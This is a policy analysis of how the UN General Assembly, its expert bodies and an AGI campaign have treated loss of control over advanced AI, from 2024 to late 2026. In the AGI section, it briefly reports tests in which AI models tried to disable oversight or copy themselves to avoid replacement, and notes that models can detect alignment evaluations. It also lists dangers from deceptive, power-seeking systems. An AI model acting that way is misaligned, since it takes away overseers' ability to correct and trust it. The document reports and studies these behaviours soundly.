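Adding words like "existential" to the search would not solve this. Leaders of island states use that word for rising seas, and "human control" usually refers to weapons. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, told the Assembly in March 2024 that AI poses "existential, universal challenges". SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* reports that her example was deepfakes undermining political debate, but a keyword search would have counted her remark as a warning about human extinction.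 Someone has to read each passage and decide which danger the speaker meant, and preferably a second person should check.

The Lancet Countdown's figures also show the risk of reading too much into a trend, since mentions of climate and health halved in three years without a similar reduction in the problem.

### The two resolutions of 2024

Thomas-Greenfield was introducing UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024.

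The resolution's stated purpose is to speed progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals for 2030 on poverty, health and related matters. It broadly defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, respectful of privacy and human rights, and oriented toward sustainable development. The definition does not include whether people can switch a system off. The dangers the resolution lists are mainly discrimination, damage to reliable information, loss of privacy and wider gaps between rich and poor countries. The list ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", its closest reference to catastrophe.

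Some of the 17 measures would still matter for frontier AI. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing and risk mitigation before deployment, channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and investment in physical security. One measure, on sharing information about managing risks, extends to "advanced artificial intelligence systems", a phrase used nowhere else in the resolution. The measure on human oversight concerns automated decisions that affect users, such as a computer's refusal of a loan, so it would apply only awkwardly to an AI agent working unsupervised inside a laboratory.

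The firmest sentence calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A lawyer could argue that an uncontrollable system poses such a risk, but the sentence covers only use. A developer could lose control of a system during training or testing, before anyone uses it.

China led the second text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building, the UN's term for giving countries the skills, equipment and institutions to do something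 themselves. His description is accurate, since "capacity-building" appears nearly 20 times in the body of the Chinese resolution and "risks" appears four times, once in a remark about open-source software.

The Assembly asked richer countries for training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu showed what discrimination concerned his government by attacking a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI. China and Zambia later hosted a meeting to follow up the resolution, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* describes as a way to bridge AI divides and share the technology's benefits equally.

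The United States and China had already accepted much stronger language in November 2023, when they were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. As Natorski notes, its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI. They also named unintended problems of control as one source of that harm. In the resolutions that the two governments brought to the Assembly over the next eight months, the equivalent passages refer to "risks and challenges". The language probably differs because the audiences did. Britain had invited a small group of countries to discuss frontier AI in particular, whereas a sponsor at the Assembly wants the support of more than a hundred governments that have little AI industry and want more.

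### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Guterres had meanwhile asked outside experts for proposals. His High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, formed in October 2023, had 39 members from 33 countries, according to *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (United Nations, 2024). The body published its final report on 19 September 2024.

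*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, was blunter than the governments had been. It says that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". The body considered an international AI agency and decided against recommending one for now, but said that states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. These were the experts' own views, which no government had to approve.

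Their best-known finding was that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives they examined, while 118 countries belonged to none. UN officials have used this ever since to argue for bringing AI to the Assembly. The finding also bears on awareness, because the sample included the Bletchley statement and its successor from Seoul, the two that dealt directly with frontier AI, and those 118 governments had signed neither.

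The experts made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Three days later, on 22 September 2024, leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation, with the *Global Digital Compact* as an annex. In the Compact, they committed to setting up the panel and the dialogue, and asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways to finance capacity-building, taking the proposed fund into account.

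Early in the Pact, leaders acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not attribute those risks to AI. In the Compact's objective on AI, they promised to assess the technology's "future directions and implications", make national approaches compatible, build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". A government could cite that last phrase whether it was worried about losing control of AI or wanted a person to review welfare decisions.

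The title of that objective became softer during negotiations. The first United Nations draft said "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". The next draft said "strengthen international governance", and the final text changed "strengthen" to "enhance", which governments can do by exchanging notes about their national laws. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, reports that stakeholders complained that the whole Compact had become vaguer in the same way.

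### What governments agreed to create in 2025

The Assembly took another eleven months to settle how the panel and the dialogue would work. It adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, by consensus on 26 August 2025. By then, governments had trimmed several features that would have helped them hear about a new danger quickly.

| | What the advisory body proposed | What the Assembly adopted |
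|---|---|---|
| Panel's regular reports | A yearly report, plus quarterly digests on AI for development | One yearly summary report, plus thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Warnings between reports | Ad hoc reports on new risks | No separate provision; up to two updates a year to the Assembly |
| Meetings of the dialogue | Twice a year, one of them focused more on risks | Once a year, for up to two days |
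| Serious AI incidents | States share them voluntarily | Not mentioned |

The Assembly gave the dialogue seven topics. Two of them, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and human oversight, are broad enough for a delegation to raise loss of control over AI, though no delegation has to respond. The word "risks" appears once in the resolution, in the instruction for the panel to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", while "capacity-building" appears three times.

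The funding arrangements perhaps indicate the Assembly's priorities better than its vocabulary does. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", with voluntary donations on top, which suggests that they were a modest priority.

Governments' statements when they adopted the resolution show the same pattern. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate stressed equitable access and warned others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a retreat on capacity-building. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarizes both statements and does not record either speaker mentioning catastrophic risk.

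### What the military exclusion leaves out

All three resolutions are limited to civilian AI. In 79/325 the limit also binds the two new bodies, and governments tightened it over successive drafts in the summer of 2025. The opening paragraph of the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only described the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain. In the third revision, the resolution itself "focuses on" civilian AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, extended the restriction to everything the two bodies do, and the Assembly kept that wording.

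The line between civilian and military uses is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. The panel may assess how reliably people can control the hospital's copy. A defense ministry's use of the model to find targets or break into networks is outside the panel's remit, even if the model fails in the same way. The exclusion also covers any government program to build very powerful AI for military advantage. Many people who worry about loss of control think a race between states would lead developers to cut corners on safety. Delegates at the Dialogue can discuss safety tests but, strictly speaking, not the military rivalry that might lead a government to skip them.

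There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The great powers would probably not have accepted a scientific panel that was allowed to study their weapons, and the Assembly addresses military AI elsewhere. Its First Committee deals with autonomous weapons, and in 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems. But states have no body that can examine one advanced system across both its civilian and military uses.

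Guterres largely ignored the line. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that when he opened the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, he called lethal autonomous weapons his "main concern" and demanded a ban. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that he also worried about powerful chips that companies design for civilian use and armies then use on the battlefield.

### From New York to Geneva

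The Dialogue had its ceremonial launch in New York on 25 September 2025, during high-level week. Lennon's preview for the UN's news service, *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, listed the prime minister of Spain and the foreign minister of Costa Rica among the speakers. Lennon also wrote that one purpose of the Dialogue was to "share significant AI incidents", an idea from the advisory body that the Assembly had left out of the resolution a month earlier.

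*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) compares the Assembly's launch with a Security Council debate on AI the day before. In the Council, Guterres insisted that humans keep authority over life-and-death decisions, and Pakistan's defense minister talked about autonomous weapons in his country's recent conflict with India. At the launch, delegates praised AI's potential for economic growth, new medicines and new sources of energy, and warned about misinformation and threats to human rights. Many of the same governments took part in both meetings, so counting the concerns raised at only one would give a misleading picture of their views.

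The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, although people often describe the Dialogue as a meeting of all 193. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital diplomacy, reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, in its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

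The best available evidence on what governments wanted from the Dialogue comes from the six months of consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, including companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. A ranking is better evidence of priorities than a speech, because people have to choose. But it doesn't show how many of those who chose "safety" meant loss of control, since the word also covers protecting children from chatbots. Governments that put capacity first may also have thought safety important, and many of them would need laboratories and trained staff before they could test an advanced model.

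Guterres told the delegates that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", without a plan or consent, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented the Scientific Panel's first report, which included evidence about weak control methods. The meeting might otherwise have spent little time on that subject.

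That evidence barely appears in the official outcome. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue and wrote a summary, in which they saw governments and others converging in four areas. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists them: AI's promise for development, provided that people weigh it against the risks; the persistent gaps in computing power, skills and data; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions advanced AI. The summary is the chairs' own reading of the discussion, and no government has agreed to it.

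People who followed the meeting disagreed about its worth. Tanner and colleagues convened a private discussion among AI policy specialists two weeks later. More than one participant thought the meeting was the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI policy, and several credited the panel's report with moving the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the proceedings abstract. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that some of the 180 practitioners and advocates at a separate gathering in Geneva on 8 July complained that such forums let people exchange views but show little of how their input affects the result.

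Outside experts had hoped for something firmer. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue produce a testing framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds at which developers must disclose information. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue could not have adopted any of this in Geneva, because the Assembly had set it up only for discussion. Extreme risks did come up in the city at an expert exchange on a possible global compact, but this was not a negotiation between governments. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, describes the exchange.

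### A divided vote in November 2026

The Assembly had adopted all three of its resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, but in late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions and reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

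The draft's wording is mild. It aims to support the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Like its predecessors, it leaves out military uses. A line quoted by Коммерсантъ, on respecting human rights "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems, closely matches a sentence in the American resolution of 2024. But the Russian envoy Dmitry Chumakov presented the draft as a stand against domination by a few states and corporations, and Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reports that its sponsors want wider access for developing countries. As far as the press accounts show, the argument was over who should have AI and how large a part the UN should play in governing it, and loss of control did not come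 up.

The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. The same 193 states sit in both bodies, so it will probably pass. The harder negotiation comes in 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, led by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Resolution 79/325 requires the ambassadors to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Delegations will then have their first chance to write loss of control into an agreed text from the Dialogue, though they may leave it out again. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

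## What came of the campaign for a special session on AGI?

Since 2024 a small network of futurists, AI researchers and former diplomats has been asking the General Assembly for a special session on AGI. Nobody else has campaigned for so long to have the Assembly discuss AGI by name, separately from AI in general. The network persuaded the Council of Presidents to commission a report, which the network's leaders discussed over dinner with a serving President of the Assembly. But by early December 2026 the Assembly had not called a special session on AGI, and no government appears to have requested one.

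### From expert studies to an open letter

The campaign grew out of research at the Millennium Project, the think tank that Jerome Glenn heads. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) describes how researchers put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts, compared the answers with an AI's, and assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), the top-rated model was a "hybrid" one, in which many kinds of organization take part and AI systems do some of the governing alongside people. The rating reflects what the participants expected to work, and nobody has tried such a system on a global scale.

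On 9 September 2024, the day before the Assembly's new session opened, the Millennium Project and two academic bodies sent an open letter to the incoming President, Philémon Yang of Cameroon. Its 230 signatories, from politics, business and universities, warned that unregulated AGI could be loose on the internet within the decade, and that people could lose control of a system able to rewrite its own code. They wanted a special session to set up a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI. The convention would have one part for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and another for AGI, and a new UN agency might follow.

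The letter came too late to influence the Global Digital Compact, which leaders adopted 13 days later after months of negotiation. It also went to Yang, who had no power to call a special session but could have lobbied governments or invited them all to an informal briefing.

### A panel for the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents took up the subject at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. According to a Korean article linked in the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), Han Seung-soo, a former prime minister of South Korea, had invited Glenn to the country. Han had also been President of the General Assembly, so this connection may explain how a think tank in Washington came to advise the Council.

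The former presidents called for a panel of AGI experts to give the Assembly a framework and guidelines. They told it to avoid duplicating existing work on AI, which in their view had concentrated on narrower systems. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on British futurist David Wood's blog, dw2, quotes much of the mandate and the finished report. The full terms of reference appear in the Dutch translation, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). The terms required the panel to raise awareness and stress urgency, and stated that a special session was probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation about AGI. The panel's main recommendation was to hold a special session, so that recommendation shouldn't be treated as an independent finding.

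Glenn chaired the panel. The other eight members were:

- Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's own Scientific Panel
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had served on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute
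- Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
- José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican specialist in international law at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk
- Mariana Todorova, a former Bulgarian member of parliament who chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch

The panel included prominent scientists from both China and the West, which made it harder to dismiss as one side's project. But most members already worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and none was a known skeptic. Their unanimous view that AGI "might well" arrive within the decade is therefore weaker evidence than the same view would be from nine researchers picked at random.

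The panel met online from January 2025 and presented a draft of its report to the Council in Bratislava that April. Wood reports that the draft was well received. By 28 May, when the report became public, the panel had formally submitted it to the President of the Assembly.

### What the report argues

The panel defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. It argued that today's dangers come mainly from people misusing AI, whereas AGI could devise and carry out harmful plans itself, faster than people could recognize and respond to them. It also argued that companies and governments racing to build AGI have strong reasons to put speed before safety. Because the effects would cross borders and national and international rules take years to set up, the panel wanted governments to start work on rules before AGI exists. It concluded that only the UN currently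 seemed able to bring every country into that work.

For the timeline, the panel cited a finding by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. This trend supports a forecast of rapid progress in software but is weaker evidence about most other kinds of work. In *Future of AGI*, a set of slides on the report, Glenn (2025) added that ten leading developers had made AGI their main goal, that investment was about ten times that of the Manhattan Project, and that experts' estimates of the time to AGI had fallen from decades to less than ten years.

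The panel's evidence on loss of control included a 2024 paper by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety group. They placed models in artificial scenarios, and some tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to avoid replacement. The tests show that the models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

The panel sorted the dangers into six classes:

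| Danger | How it could happen | Who would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible consequences | Deceptive, self-improving systems become part of infrastructure, and people cannot restore reliable oversight | The AI systems |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AGI helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or controls large swarms of armed drones | Mostly states and armed groups |
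| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Powerful cyberattacks hit energy, finance, transport, communications or health care | Mostly criminals and terrorists |
| Concentrated power, inequality and instability | A few countries or companies dominate the economy; unemployment and propaganda spread; states fight over AGI | Governments and owners of AGI |
| Existential risks | People misuse AGI to cause mass harm, or a misaligned system seeks power to carry out its own objectives | People or AI systems |
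| Loss of future benefits | Poor management costs humanity what AGI could have provided | Governments, through inaction |

These classes overlap a good deal, since a system that nobody can regain control of is also an existential risk. But the mixture is politically useful, because a government that finds talk of AI seizing power absurd can still worry about cyberattacks, or about a few companies controlling most of the world's economy.

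The sixth class covers benefits for developing countries, which have mostly asked the Assembly for access to AI. The panel said AGI could bring personalized medicine, cures for cancer, cell regeneration, individualized education and an end to poverty. It also said AGI could speed up scientific discovery, help with climate change and contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals. The panel wanted these benefits distributed fairly but proposed no fund, formula or timetable, and it did not explain how any of them would reach poor countries.

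### The four proposals

The panel proposed four items for the special session to consider. First, a **global AGI observatory** would track research and give member states early warnings. It would draw on the Scientific Panel and on a UNESCO method for assessing how ready countries are to manage AI. Leaders would learn how quickly AGI was approaching and, ideally, find out about dangerous capabilities before they were in the news. But companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and the panel did not explain how the observatory would get it. UNESCO's method would be little help because it examines a country's laws and institutions rather than what the newest models can do.

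A **certification system** would show governments which AGI systems were safe enough to trust, but the published report does not describe it. Under that heading, both the English and Dutch versions mistakenly repeat an earlier paragraph about the need for strong institutions. According to Glenn's slides, certifiers would verify that a system follows human values, stays under control, does not deceive people and came from a secure development process.

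Glenn also outlined how certification might work with national licenses. Governments would check developers' security and vet their staff, and a UN authority would verify the licensing. Users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. They would also accept a "safety pause link" connecting their system to a national authority, which would be linked to the UN.

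Nobody knows how to carry out the central test. The panel wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing these dangers with high confidence. It also cited evidence that a model could often tell when it was being evaluated for alignment, and such a model might behave well only during the test. An honest certifier might have to refuse every application for years, though leaders would at least learn something important from the refusals.

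The third proposal, a **framework convention**, would be a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves the details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. It would define levels of risk and match each to an international response, from technical standards and licenses up to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. It would also contain "red lines or tripwires", so that leaders would know in advance which developments should trigger action. The panel did not suggest any thresholds, so states would still have to do the hardest bargaining. They might also agree on the aims and postpone the limits, as they did on climate.

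Fourth, the panel wanted a quick **feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI**. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The panel warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. A study could show leaders what inspectors would need to see, what an agency would cost and whether the countries with leading developers would let inspectors in. This request was more cautious than the 2024 letter's. It was also easier for a government to support, since the Secretary-General's advisory body had recently decided against recommending an agency for the time being.

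The report contains no draft resolution, so a government persuaded by the panel would have had to write its own. Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, began with a text that delegations could amend and vote on.

### Briefings and a second letter

When the report came out in May 2025, the Millennium Project expected official UN briefings "in the coming months" and urged readers to circulate it in their foreign ministries. On 8 September, the Millennium Project announced in *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) that the report was also likely to come up at a Security Council debate on 24 September. Glenn's *Mini Trip Report* (2025), his account of that week, does not mention the debate but says that "arrangements are being made" to brief UN members.

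In New York, Glenn and Todorova discussed the report with members of the Council of Presidents, and Annalena Baerbock, the new President of the Assembly, joined the Council for dinner. The conversation covered AGI, the idea of a Scientific Panel working group on it, UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Glenn also spoke at a conference attended by Gordon Brown and perhaps 20 other former heads of government, and at an AI safety event sponsored by several research groups and the governments of Singapore, Canada and India. The Millennium Project (2025) reports that the Council adopted a declaration that mentions AGI, and that the week's meetings were "paving the way" for an informal group of countries to lead on the subject.

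Glenn said the week had substantially increased awareness. He may well be right about the people he met, though he did not report measuring their awareness before and after. Many of them had left office, and a former president or prime minister has to persuade a current one before a government will act.

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, a group of scholars and former officials best known for its 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, published a second open letter. Its more than 30 signatories included Glenn and many of the Club's members. They wrote to the President of the Assembly, the Secretary-General, the UN's technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. The Millennium Project's *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026) lists their four requests: a special session, immediate distribution of the Council's report, briefings for member states and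 a focus on AGI within the Scientific Panel.

The second and third requests show how little had happened. About ten months after the panel submitted its report to the President's office, its supporters were still asking that office to send the report to governments and arrange a briefing. None of the people they addressed could call a special session alone, and neither could Yang in 2024.

The signatories argued for urgency partly because they thought the Scientific Panel would be too slow. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn said it would "take a year to produce its first findings", by which time AI would have advanced several generations. But the panel published a preliminary report within four months of the letter. UN News quoted its co-chair, Maria Ressa, as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human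 species were already "too high". The campaign was still waiting for its briefing when governments received this warning from an official UN body.

Glenn returned to the Council of Presidents in May 2026, apparently during a trip to Shanghai and Hangzhou. The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Briefs UN Leaders and Tech Pioneers in China* (2026) reports that the Council helped to organize and sponsor the trip. In his slides, Glenn gave the former presidents a fairly concrete test for when to shut a system down, which he attributed to the head of Microsoft AI. Under this test, a system becomes dangerous when it can improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement.

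Another slide stated, without enough explanation, that half of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction through failure to control AI. That figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Fewer than 200 people answered the question, which covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A much larger survey in 2023 produced broadly similar results, with 38 to 51 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The slide was not wildly wrong, but a former president who repeated it to a skeptical foreign minister would have trouble defending it.

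The last slide still listed a request by member states for a special session as "for discussion", along with more letters from the Club of Rome, a draft treaty that Villalobos was leading at the Future of Life Institute, and a resolution to set up a committee of willing states to study a UN agency. Glenn also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, could draft model laws for licensing AGI. That would let the campaign make progress in individual countries without waiting for the Assembly.

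### How close the request came

The campaign can show that its report reached the office of the Assembly's President, members of the Council, and people at conferences and side events. Volunteers helped translate the report, and it was available in nine languages by November 2025. In its own accounts, the campaign names no government that adopted the request. The informal group of countries it hoped for in September 2025 does not seem to have appeared publicly either.

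No foreign ministry seems to have asked the Secretary-General to poll the members, so the campaign still has none of the 97 states it needs for a majority. Some governments may be privately sympathetic but afraid of losing a poll, and the campaign has not found one willing to take that risk.

Governments also had other ways to act by September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation's review of that month's high-level week, describes AI governance advancing through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's existing processes. A special session would have to offer governments something these did not.

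The campaigners have at least become clearer about whom to ask. In November 2025 Glenn told his audience to write to their presidents and foreign ministers, who can request a session, and Wood had given similar advice in May. In June 2025 Glenn aimed to get an Assembly session leading to an international agency, national licensing systems and a new EU law on AGI, all within three years, half of which has now passed.

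### "UN sounds alarm"

Nine outside experts had written the report for a council of former officials, and no member state had approved it, but press coverage made it look more official than it was. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* both opened by saying that the United Nations had warned about AGI. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025) went further and credited "the UN's top leadership".

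The mistake is easy to make. All three outlets named the Council, but "United Nations Council of Presidents of the General Assembly" sounds like a governing body. Several expert groups also have similar names. The Council's High-Level Expert Panel on AGI is separate from both the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI and the Scientific Panel. The Millennium Project has itself added to the confusion by calling Glenn's group the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel".

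These headlines probably brought the report more readers than accurate ones would have. But they could backfire, because a diplomat who tells a minister that "the UN" wants a treaty on AGI, and then has to correct this, will be less inclined to raise the subject again.

### Objections to the request

Critics can fairly object that the campaign has no stable definition of AGI. The panel's terms of reference stated that no definition was generally accepted, and described AGI as a system that did not yet exist but could learn, edit its own code and act autonomously. The panel's report required only human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. By March 2026, the signatories of the Club of Rome letter, reprinted in *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026), believed that early forms of AGI had already been announced.

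Glenn in effect replies by dividing AGI into early, middle and later stages, so that people who disagree about the present can still discuss what comes next. This division would work better if the request for a session specified a stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so vagueness need not prevent a debate, though it does make it hard to say what a treaty would cover.

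The timeline is also speculative. The panel admitted that uncertainty made the technology's benefits and risks hard to predict, but saw this as a reason to prepare a broad framework early. Fucsko, who supports the letter, similarly argues that AI can change several times while international institutions are still organizing a response. This is a good argument for starting to talk, because little would be lost if AGI came late. It is a weaker argument for negotiating detailed rules now, as the long talks over seabed mining suggest.

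Fucsko goes too far in treating the Club of Rome letter as a sign of emerging expert consensus. Many of its signatories work on sustainability or futures research. The letter quotes leading AI scientists, but their worry about extinction does not mean they agree that a special session is the remedy.

The objection that the proposals would duplicate other UN work has become stronger since the report came out. The panel had argued that its observatory would support the planned Scientific Panel, and that a special session would help deliver the promised global dialogue on AI. Three months after the report, the Assembly created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to a UN transcript, Baerbock opened an informal meeting of the whole Assembly to brief members on the Scientific Panel. The campaign had wanted a similar meeting for its own report.

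The Club of Rome signatories replied that the Scientific Panel's terms do not reflect the urgency of AGI, and asked for one of its working groups to focus on governing AGI. They had a point, since Bengio told Glenn that the panel has no AGI working group. But a working group would need far less political support than a special session. A government that wants to raise AGI with the other 192 member states can do so when the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, without first persuading 96 of them to agree to a special session.

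## How do campaigners and researchers reach leaders and their delegations, and does it work?

Campaigners can raise advanced AI with governments outside the Assembly's formal meetings by publishing a statement, briefing diplomats, hosting a panel during high-level week, or lobbying the politicians at home who influence a delegation's instructions. These methods often win signatures and meetings. The best experiment on political leaders found that a 45-minute briefing could lead Brazilian mayors to adopt a policy of sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Nobody seems to have shown a similar effect on a head of government's decisions about advanced AI.

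### Briefings, events and exercises

Ambassadors in New York mostly speak and vote on instructions from their foreign ministries, and officials draft most of what leaders say in the general debate. Outside groups therefore spend more time with diplomats and advisers than with leaders.

A private briefing is probably the cheapest way to reach leaders and their delegations, since it takes only a room, a few experts and a morning. On 5 February 2026 the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, invited ambassadors, UN officials, companies and campaigners to its New York office for two hours. According to its *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they discussed how to make good use of the UN's new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. A diplomat could have learned a lot there about those bodies, but little about why people fear losing control of an AI system.

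Training courses take longer and can cover the technology itself. In February 2024 the UN's training institute, UNITAR, ran a day-long seminar on AI governance on two consecutive days to prepare UN missions to negotiate the Global Digital Compact. Its partners were Costa Rica's mission and the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. UNITAR (2024) reported that more than 60 people from dozens of countries attended. The Compact, which leaders adopted seven months later, does not mention loss of control. The training may still have improved delegates' understanding without changing the text, because delegates have to follow instructions however much they know. AI courses also vary widely in subject. One that UNITAR (2025) ran with Chile's mission at UN headquarters in March 2025 dealt with bias and the empowerment of women.

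AI Safety Connect is a series of side events about advanced AI. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded the think tank The Future Society, started it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and brought it to the Assembly that September. They planned for about 100 participants. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a twice-yearly model, with one gathering at the international AI summit and one at the Assembly.

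Publicity for the New York event, published in Electronics Media as *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks*, described it as a sign that AI safety was becoming as urgent as climate change and nuclear security. The officials who opened the event were more restrained. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reports that Finland's foreign minister talked about human rights and humanitarian law, Singapore's digital minister about earning public trust, and India's technology secretary about wider access. The warnings came from the scientists who spoke next. Yoshua Bengio told the audience that researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people", and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should build certain systems.

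No official spoke for the United States (Axios, 2025), the government whose consent matters most, although people involved with safety institutes in China, Canada and Singapore took part. A year later Finland helped to lead the call for control of frontier AI, and Singapore signed it. The event may not deserve credit for this, because a government that sends a minister to an AI safety event probably already takes an interest in the subject.

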